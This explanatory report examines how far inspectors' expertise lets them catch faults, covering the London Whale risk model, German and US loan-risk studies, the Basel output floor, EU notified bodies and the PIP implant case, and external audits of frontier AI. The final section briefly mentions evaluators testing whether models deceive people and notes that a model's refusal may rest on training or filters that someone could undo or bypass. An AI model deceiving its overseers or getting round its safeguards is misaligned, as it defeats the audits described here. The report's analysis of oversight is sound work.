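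A task force of JPMorgan managers later examined the model. Its developer had not built a value-at-risk model before. Staff ran it by copying data from one spreadsheet to another by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which is half the sum. This error probably made the market's movements look half as large as they were. The bank had a separate group to review models, as SR 11-7 recommended, but that group asked for only limited backtesting and did not question the results enough, while the traders wanted the new model approved quickly.

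The OCC had examiners working permanently inside the bank. The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. The bank's regular reports showed the examiners that the office had exceeded limits, and the bank had also told them that a new model was coming. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reported from the subcommittee's hearing that OCC officials had focused on parts of the bank they thought riskier. When Senator Carl Levin asked one of them whether the new risk measure should have been a red flag, the official said yes.

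The examiners also lacked some important information because JPMorgan left data on the derivatives portfolio out of its routine reports and did not tell the OCC how fast the portfolio was growing. But the subcommittee found that the OCC had tolerated these gaps and had not noticed when some monthly reports from the bank's investment office stopped arriving. In April, after newspapers wrote about the trades, the examiners asked the bank for an explanation and at first accepted its assurances.

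To find the spreadsheet error, an examiner would have needed to obtain the file, read the formula and know what it should have been. But she could have asked why the measured risk had halved while the office was over its limit without doing any of that. Under the detection model, the main failures were therefore in coverage and action. The official who saw a red flag in 2013 already knew the outcome, and a large bank exceeds many limits for harmless reasons. Still, a risk figure that halves when the formula changes is unusual enough to justify a question.

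In February, another of JPMorgan's models, which estimated possible losses over a full year, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. A risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The bank had reason to be cautious about the model because it was new, but it was much quicker to accept the one that halved its estimate of the portfolio's risk.

The case also exposed a weakness in backtesting. Mother Jones reported that managers pressed the traders to change how they valued their positions, understating losses by about $660 million over several months. A backtest compares the model's predictions with the losses the bank records, so if traders understate those losses, the count of exceptions may be too low. The examiner can run the test with little expertise only if someone she trusts has checked the prices.

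### What replaced SR 11-7, and the rules for AI models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, including the expectation that the people who provide it have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. It also keeps the main parts of validation but is less specific about how banks should organise the work.

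The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not require an annual review, and the timing depends on the model and how the bank uses it. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is sensible in principle, because a separate department can do poor work, as JPMorgan's did. But examiners need more expertise to apply it, because they can look up who reports to whom but must understand a model to judge how rigorously it was reviewed.

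The examiner also has less power to object. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, so the practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests. But an examiner who finds a weak validation now has to show that it amounts to an unsafe practice, which is harder than pointing to a missing document. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could hinder oversight of growing risks from AI.

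The agencies also withdrew some of the examiners' instructions. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), cancels the agency's handbook booklet on models and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scores. Experienced examiners will remember what the booklet contained, but new ones will have less guidance to rely on.

The 2026 guidance covers some AI. A machine learning model that estimates which borrowers will default is subject to the same principles as an older statistical model. The guidance says that examining the theory behind a model may not always be practical, and mentions comparing the model with others or using methods that help to interpret its results. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves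 which controls are suitable for these systems.

The agencies announced in April that they would formally ask for information on how banks use AI. By June, they were already questioning banks about this in private, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight and the risks of relying on outside suppliers.

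The framework suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This suits an examiner with limited expertise, since she can find out what a system is allowed to do without understanding how it works. It helps her decide where to look, but she would need to know more to judge whether the bank had tested the system well.

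Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework that creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Under the framework, the principles for older models may be useful for the systems it covers, but banks can adapt how often and how independently they check those systems. Suppliers may update a model continuously, and the same question can produce different answers, so a validation could be out of date soon after the bank completes it.

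State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have their own manual. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the regulators' umbrella group published a list of questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and levels of risk. This list helps examiners who would not otherwise know what to ask for, but they still have to interpret the replies. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident and argues that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely.

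### How accurate the banks' estimates were

The London Whale is a single case, and investigators examined it only because the trades lost money. Researchers have also studied large numbers of ordinary loans, comparing what banks told supervisors with better evidence.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) uses German loan records to study banks' risk models. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own models and others with fixed risk weights. Comparing loans inside the same bank at the same time largely ruled out management or the economy as the reason for differences between the two groups.

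In a working-paper version of the study, the models' default probabilities were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error when the estimate may be only 1%. Loans made under the model-based system had lower risk weights than other loans, but defaulted more often and lost more money. The understatement of risk was greatest at the banks that stood to gain most from it.

Part of the error could be bad luck, because the period included the financial crisis, when defaults rose everywhere. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models made look safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk and priced it in. An examiner could check for this fairly simply by comparing the interest rate on a loan with the risk the bank reports for it.

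In their 2018 paper *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied US loans that several banks had made jointly to the same borrower. Each bank estimated the probability that the borrower would default, so the estimates should have been similar. Honest banks might still disagree because they had different data or methods, but their disagreements should not depend on how much capital each bank had.

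Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Averaged over a portfolio, the differences in estimated default probability reached 1 percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, where understating risk saves more capital or is harder for an outsider to notice. Risk estimates from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that the estimates contained less real information.

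Neither study proves that anyone at a particular bank lied. A bank that is short of capital may simply look harder for reasons to lower its risk estimates than to raise them. Either way, the examiner receives well-documented estimates that lean in the bank's favour. She could detect this more easily by comparing several banks than by studying one bank's model, because the error shows up as a difference between figures that ought to agree.

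The European Central Bank (ECB) tried a much more intensive approach. When it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it inherited many models that national supervisors had already approved. In its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, inspectors used a common method to carry out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB allowed the banks to keep using models, but the corrections and limits it imposed raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the examined models by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion. At the minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, that would require €22 billion of additional capital.

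Some of the increase came from stricter and more uniform rules rather than from errors that earlier examiners had missed. The review still shows that inspectors can find many faults in models they did not build if they have enough time, direct access and a method for comparing banks. It doesn't show how many faults they missed. The review took about five years, and the banks kept changing their models during that time.

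### A limit on how far to trust a model

The Basel Committee responded to doubts about banks' models partly by restricting their use. In the final part of its Basel III reforms, agreed in 2017, it stopped banks from using their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. It also withdrew the most flexible kind of model for loans to large companies, which seldom default and so provide little data for checking an estimate. Where banks could still use models, it set minimum values for some of the inputs.

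The committee then added an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can together reduce its capital requirement. A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standardised weights that regulators set for everyone. The total it uses for capital must be at least 72.5% of the standardised figure. If the standardised figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

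An examiner can apply the floor without understanding why the model produced €60 billion. The floor limits how much capital an undetected error can save the bank, although it does not detect the error or make the model more accurate. It also weakens the bank's incentive to look for favourable assumptions, because once the bank has reached the floor, lowering the estimate further does not reduce the capital it must hold.

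Banks object that the floor makes capital less sensitive to risk. Suppose another bank has the same standardised figure of €100 billion, but its loans are riskier and its models correctly produce €72 billion. Both banks must use €72.5 billion, although one is much safer. The safer bank could replace some of its good loans with riskier ones that pay more interest, and it would need no extra capital until its models' total passed the floor. The same problem with fixed weights led the Basel Committee to allow models. Lenders with many low-risk mortgages have particular reason to complain, since their records may support much lower weights than the standardised ones.

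Supporters of the floor reply that capital under the model-based system depended on the risk that banks reported, not directly on their actual risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that reported and actual risk moved in opposite directions, with lower weights on loans that lost more money. The committee also made the standardised weights more detailed, for instance by taking account of a mortgage's size relative to the home's value. A bank whose models give a result between 72.5% and 100% of the standardised figure still benefits from measuring its risk well.

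This reply is more convincing for some banks than for others. The floor is a real cost to a bank that models its risks honestly and makes safe loans, and it may push that bank towards riskier lending. An examiner who could reliably identify such banks would not need the floor, but evidence from Germany and the United States suggests that examiners often could not. The exact figure of 72.5% is harder to defend, because it was a compromise between countries whose banks relied on models to different degrees.

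The floor also depends on the standardised weights being roughly right. European rules gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero, so a floor set at 72.5% of that weight would also be zero. In 2012, private investors in those bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

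## EU notified bodies: certifiers chosen and paid by the manufacturer

The EU's notified bodies check products such as pacemakers and breast implants before sale. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the state, they are mostly private companies that compete for manufacturers' business. A certifier therefore needs enough expertise to find a fault and the willingness to report it to the manufacturer that pays for the check.

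### From the member state to the factory

An authority in each member state designates and monitors these companies. The state notifies the European Commission and the other member states of its choice, which is why the companies are called "notified bodies". A manufacturer can apply to a body in any member state. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer may put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) counted 51 bodies designated for medical devices as of October 2025.

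EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Manufacturers of most class I devices, such as sticking plasters, can declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. For the higher classes, a notified body examines the company's written procedures for designing, making and checking its products (its quality system) and visits the factory to see whether staff follow them. It also reads the technical file, which describes the design and presents the test results and clinical evidence. It reads this file for every device in class III, the riskiest, and for a selection of devices in the middle classes. It sometimes tests samples of the devices.

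Auditing a quality system is an indirect way to find a fault. An auditor at the insulin-pump factory might confirm that the company has a software testing procedure and that engineers sign the forms, without learning that nobody tested what happens when a traveller resets the clock. The member state's authority is even further from the product. It audits the notified body, checks its personnel files and reviews some of its assessments, so it judges the people who judge the manufacturer's procedures. In Downer's account, the FAA also judges people, but they are engineers who have at least worked on the aircraft.

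### Where expertise is thin

A notified body may certify only the types of device for which the authority has found it competent. Each type has a code. The European Commission found that bodies had obtained 92 per cent of the codes they applied for, but that few bodies covered some highly complex devices, such as pacemakers and other active implants.

The codes do some good by helping certifiers turn away products they don't understand. Of 1,149 applications that notified bodies refused, 631 were for products outside the body's designation. But a code covers a broad type of device, so, like an auditor's professional certificate, it mostly shows knowledge of the field.

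Assessing clinical evidence takes different expertise from auditing a factory. An experienced factory auditor may not know whether a two-year study of a hip implant is useful evidence about a device that should last for twenty. Under the rules that applied until 2021, national authorities and manufacturers reported major differences in how thoroughly notified bodies assessed this evidence. In a survey for the Commission, 71.2 per cent of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. That figure may be too high, because notified bodies have a reason to blame manufacturers for delays. But a reviewer still has to know the subject well to notice what a report leaves out.

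Competition for clients can make a lack of expertise more dangerous. Suppose each notified body has an 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous design. If their judgements were independent, a manufacturer that could try five bodies in turn would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one that approved it. The real chance would probably be lower. The law now forbids manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once and requires them to declare earlier refusals, but they can still ask several bodies for quotations and form an impression of which will be easiest to satisfy.

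A strict notified body risks losing customers, while one whose staff miss a problem doesn't run that risk, at least until patients are harmed. Notified bodies therefore have less commercial reason to hire experts than their role would suggest. A shortage of certifiers weakens this pressure, because a body with a long queue can easily replace a client it loses.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades, according to Reuters. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, which meant the notified body also had to examine their design.

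TÜV approved implants containing medical-grade silicone, but PIP was using much cheaper industrial silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

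An announced visit gives a dishonest company time to remove incriminating evidence. The documents TÜV did review described the approved product, so a company that kept them in order could appear to comply while making something else. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP was using industrial silicone, and the company shut that year. Thousands of women around the world had suffered harm.

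TÜV said that the fraud "was undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). A French appeal court disagreed in 2021. The judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

An auditor could find such a discrepancy with simple arithmetic and no knowledge of silicone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes 100,000 implants a year and each needs 300 grams of gel. It should buy about 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes, the approved gel can account for only a third of the implants, and the auditor can ask what is in the rest. A careful fraudster might forge the invoices too, but they would then have to match the supplier's accounts, and a laboratory could still test an implant taken from a hospital.

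TÜV's claim is more plausible if it means that its auditors could not have detected the fraud with the methods they used. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that TÜV maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. The courts then had to decide whether the law had required it to do more.

### When a notified body must look further

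Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. A German appeal court found that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the 1993 medical devices directive required.

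The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to find out whether its certificate could remain valid. The directive allowed it to visit unannounced, demand information and order tests, and the court held that the body's discretion over these powers was limited.

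This ruling leaves a gap, because a notified body that examines very little will find little evidence of problems and so may seldom trigger its own duty to investigate. In the PIP case, the best evidence was in business records that a notified body did not ordinarily have to examine. An auditor who lacks the expertise to recognize a complaint as unusual will also see no reason to act on it.

The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* discusses what this means for medical devices and for private certification in the EU generally.

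French courts have changed their position on TÜV's liability more than once. A lower court found it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, an appeal court awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case that covered more than 13,000 women. *Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling* describes a separate Paris case brought by 2,700 women, in which an appeal court upheld a finding of negligence.

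The Court of Cassation ruled on the matter again in January and June 2024. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarises the court's position that a certifier can be liable if it should have carried out unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have detected the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites the same two rulings. This liability gives a certifier a financial reason to look for faults, which may offset its wish to keep the client.

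### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system with a fake product. Reporters created documents for the Changi TMH, a large metal-on-metal hip implant (with a metal ball and socket) based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

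According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer, and bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip implant. One certifier's representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and one body's fee depended on whether the device passed. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* describes accusations that certifiers offered advice on presenting products made elsewhere as local. Cohen's *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (2012) describes a meeting at a certifier's office in Seoul during the investigation's search for a licence.

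These results don't give a detection rate for notified bodies. There were more than 70 at the time, by the BMJ's count, and the reporters may have approached those they expected to be lax. A provisional approval was also not a certificate. The law required an inspection of the manufacturer's premises before certification, and the Changi had no factory.

The investigation is better evidence about incentives than about expertise, since the certifiers were speaking freely to someone they thought was a customer. It is less clear whether the bodies that approved the hip failed to recognise the danger or preferred not to raise it. The recall was public, so any orthopaedic specialist should have known about it. If nobody at a certifier knew, it lacked field knowledge that it could have gained by hiring a specialist. But if somebody knew and said nothing, more expertise might not have changed the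 decision.

### Fraud and weak design need different checks

PIP's implants were dangerous because the company did not make them as it had described. An auditor with modest expertise could have exposed this by arriving unannounced, comparing purchases with output, or sending an implant to a laboratory. In the detection model, coverage was low because nobody looked in the right place, though recognition would have been easy.

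The fault in the Changi hip was in its file. A factory could have followed the approved drawings perfectly, and an auditor arriving on any day could have checked every component and found that all of them matched the file. To recognise the fault, someone had to understand how metal surfaces wear inside the body and whether results from other hips applied to this one.

Ordering more surprise visits in response to fraud will therefore do little about bad designs. Hiring more clinical experts to read files would not have stopped PIP, because its file described an acceptable product.

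### What the 2017 Regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 2021. It contains remedies for both kinds of fault.

Staff who review a device must now have a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products, two of them in work related to the device or technology. Each notified body must also employ people who can challenge a manufacturer's clinical data on scientific grounds. These rules should improve reviewers' knowledge of the field, but much of the required experience comes from industry, and reviewers may bring the industry's assumptions with them.

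Before a member state designates a notified body, a joint team with experts from the Commission and other member states assesses the applicant. This makes it harder for one country to approve a weak certifier whose certificates would be valid across the EU.

The Regulation also made unannounced audits compulsory. A notified body must carry out at least one every five years and test samples, and it must normally make a planned surveillance visit each year. Under the five-year rule, PIP would have received at least two surprise visits in the decade when TÜV made none.

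For certain high-risk devices, an independent expert panel can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence before the body issues a certificate. The body doesn't have to follow the panel's opinion, but it must explain any decision not to. A panel might well have objected to the Changi hip. But because a panel works from documents, it could not have known what PIP put in its implants.

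### What the remedies have achieved and cost

The European Commission found that the Regulation had strengthened oversight and clinical requirements, but could not show how much safer devices had become, because the old system had produced no consolidated safety statistics for comparison and many products were still on the market under old certificates. No major safety crisis has occurred since the change, but this is only weak evidence of success, since PIP sold implants for almost two decades before anyone caught it.

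Some signs suggest that scrutiny has increased. Assessors found failings in applicant notified bodies, mostly in their resources and processes, so the new rules at least exposed weaknesses. The expert panels received 77 submissions in 2024, including some for diagnostic tests, and had issued 31 opinions since they began. But national authorities still supervise the bodies separately and in different ways, so the bodies also differ in how they assess devices.

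The higher standards also led to long waits. Designating a notified body took 1,041 days on average, although the most recent one took 745. Much of this time went on checking and approving the body's plans to correct its shortcomings. A body that wants to cover another type of device has to repeat the whole process, and by 2025 authorities had completed only three of nine such requests. This discourages bodies from adding expertise in the new technologies where the system needs it most.

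Too few notified bodies had qualified when the Regulation took effect, and the EU has had to extend the deadline for moving older devices to the new rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. A certificate that covers both the quality system and the product usually takes 13 to 24 months, with notified bodies and manufacturers each accounting for about half of that time. More than 1,500 full-time posts at notified bodies, over 30 per cent of the total, are in administration and support instead of assessment.

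This can hurt patients as well as companies. Some manufacturers have withdrawn devices for small groups of patients because certification costs more than the sales would justify, and others now launch new products first in the United States. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) calls the costs disproportionate, particularly for small firms. An inspector who catches more faults but takes two years may leave some patients worse off, and nobody has good enough data to compare the gains and losses.

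### The Commission's plan to relax the rules

In December 2025 the Commission put forward the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would keep notified bodies but reduce much of their work.

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits at least every five years | Fraud in production | Only "for-cause" |
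| Yearly surveillance audits | Fraud and declining quality | Every two years if there are no safety issues; remote audits possible |
| Expert-panel review of certain high-risk devices | Weak design or clinical evidence | Only class III implants, unless the Commission adds others |
| Joint teams that assess notified bodies | Weak or lenient certifiers | Joint monitoring at least every two years, replacing a full reassessment every five |

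The change to unannounced audits would bring back something close to the rule in the *Schmitt* case, under which a body had to investigate when it had evidence of a problem. The PIP case is a strong argument against the change, because PIP's certifier saw no reason to make a surprise visit in ten years. Random visits also deter fraud at companies that nobody suspects. But most manufacturers are honest, and auditors who spend less time on them could spend more on companies with worrying records.

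Whether that works depends on how auditors learn that a company has a problem. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to get access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, so they can base their oversight on risk. The Commission planned to release the database's module for safety incidents only after other parts became compulsory in May 2026. A notified body without such data would depend largely on what the manufacturer reported. Team-NB (2026), an association of notified bodies, has drafted its own amendments on surveillance, including a legal definition of "for-cause".

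Narrowing the expert panels' role would remove a check on design. The devices that would no longer need a panel's review include medium-to-high-risk powered devices that deliver medicines, such as many insulin pumps. The proposal would also let manufacturers rely on clinical data from a similar device without a contract for access to its technical file. This would avoid duplicate studies, but assessors would need more expertise to judge whether the two devices were similar in the ways that mattered.

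Other parts of the plan could improve expertise. The panels would cover more subjects and could advise notified bodies directly, and the Commission would be able to set their fees. Fixed fees would stop notified bodies from competing on price, but they could still compete by being easy to satisfy. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor, as researchers have tried elsewhere, would address that problem more directly.

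The European Commission estimates that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year but did not carry out a formal impact assessment. When it asked for evidence before drafting them, companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 valid submissions, and consumer organisations sent one. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Commission has also drafted separate rules on how notified bodies carry out assessments, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) explains.

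### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses notified bodies for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a lift, the product's notified body must check the AI requirements too. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside product law, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. Of these, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, and their developers can avoid one by fully applying official technical standards. Developers of the other listed systems assess themselves.

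Where a notified body is involved, the Act gives it considerable access. It examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation, and can obtain the data used to train and test the system. It must run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. It can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. An assessor has to explain why she needs this access, so she must understand the system well enough to know what she cannot learn from the documents.

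An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Certifiers may need the extra time. A new body that applied in December 2026 and waited as long as the most recent medical one would not be designated until December 2028. The AI Act does not require a joint European team to assess applicants, which may make designation quicker but also removes a check on their competence.

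The Commission's proposal would exempt medical devices that contain AI from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and let the Commission set AI rules for them under medical device law where needed. The notified bodies that certify these devices would still have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements for certifiers.

Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. A notified body may examine a medical device built on such a model, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the model's developer.

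## Where the expertise gap lies in frontier AI audits

### Who inspects frontier AI

The EU's AI Office is one of a few public bodies that examine frontier models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and appoint outside experts to help. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

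The US body, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A body this small can lose much of its expertise when three people leave. CAISSI also gets help from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test from Scale to help agencies judge the risks that models pose in chemistry. Scale also supplies AI developers with training data.

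Outside government, specialist evaluators such as METR, a US non-profit, and Apollo Research design tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave, for example whether they deceive people. Commercial assurance firms examine companies' financial, security and privacy controls, and some now examine AI as well. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

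Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators could only query a model from outside. Government institutes had begun to see internal documents and the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Confidential contracts set the terms, and developers could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Most assessments were one-off tests of models and covered little of how the company itself worked. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

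### What the Accord and the laws require

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The Accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

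On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has set the internal standards that the auditor will apply.

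The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the Accord, she assesses whether the controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, under which companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". She might check a control by confirming that staff investigated every alert from a monitoring system. Judging whether the model is safe takes much more expertise, because she would need to know what the monitoring system misses.

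Desai points out that the Accord leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The objection is sound, although Schellman would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws requiring large frontier developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully covers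 information security, misuse and unintended behaviour, and partly covers social harms.

Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The audits begin in 2028. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban on financial interests does not remove the auditor's wish to keep a client, because the developer still hires the auditor.

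The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The law requires that framework to address subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to comply than one that has committed to precise limits.

The federal government is secretly writing its own standard for cyber risks. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The government asks participating developers to give it access to models above the benchmark's threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which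 models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Seven things a developer has

Cen and colleagues list seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who challenge them in court. The same seven exist between a developer and its auditor. The table gives examples from audits and the problem that would remain if the developer shared each one.

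| Source of asymmetry | Example in an audit | Problem that sharing leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's weights (its parameters) | The auditor must know which of many versions matters |
| Data | Training text and people's ratings of the model's answers | She must know what to search for |
| Documentation | Design decisions and internal risk assessments | Staff leave things out, often without noticing |
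| Logs | Records of how the system behaves in use | Rare failures are hard to find among ordinary events |
| Expertise | Skill in testing models and interpreting the results | The developer cannot hand it over in a file |
| Compute | Enough chips to run large tests | She still has to design the tests |
| Infrastructure | The developer's own tools for training and testing | She works with tools that the developer knows better |

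A willing developer could provide the model, data, documentation and logs, which are mainly information, and could also lend compute and tools. But the auditor needs expertise to benefit from any of these, as the right-hand column shows.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If a developer won't release its model's weights, an outsider may be able to learn much the same from fuller documentation and enough compute for systematic tests. This could help auditors, because developers have good reason to guard weights that a thief could run without the company's safeguards. But auditors have to work out which documents and tests would show them what they wanted to learn from the weights. The developer may also prefer the substitute that reveals least, even if it makes the auditors' work much harder.

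Some questions are hard to answer by querying a model, however well the auditor chooses her queries. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid. It may not know how, it may know but have learned in training to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. It would be most reassuring if the model didn't know, because someone might bypass a filter or undo the training. An auditor could tell these explanations apart more easily by testing a version without the safeguards, if she knew that one existed and the developer let her use it.

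### Where each kind of inspector falls short

Specialist evaluators can roughly match a developer in field knowledge, such as how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities and how a badly designed test can mislead. They have less system knowledge because they don't work at the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Most of these errors come from a lack of system knowledge.

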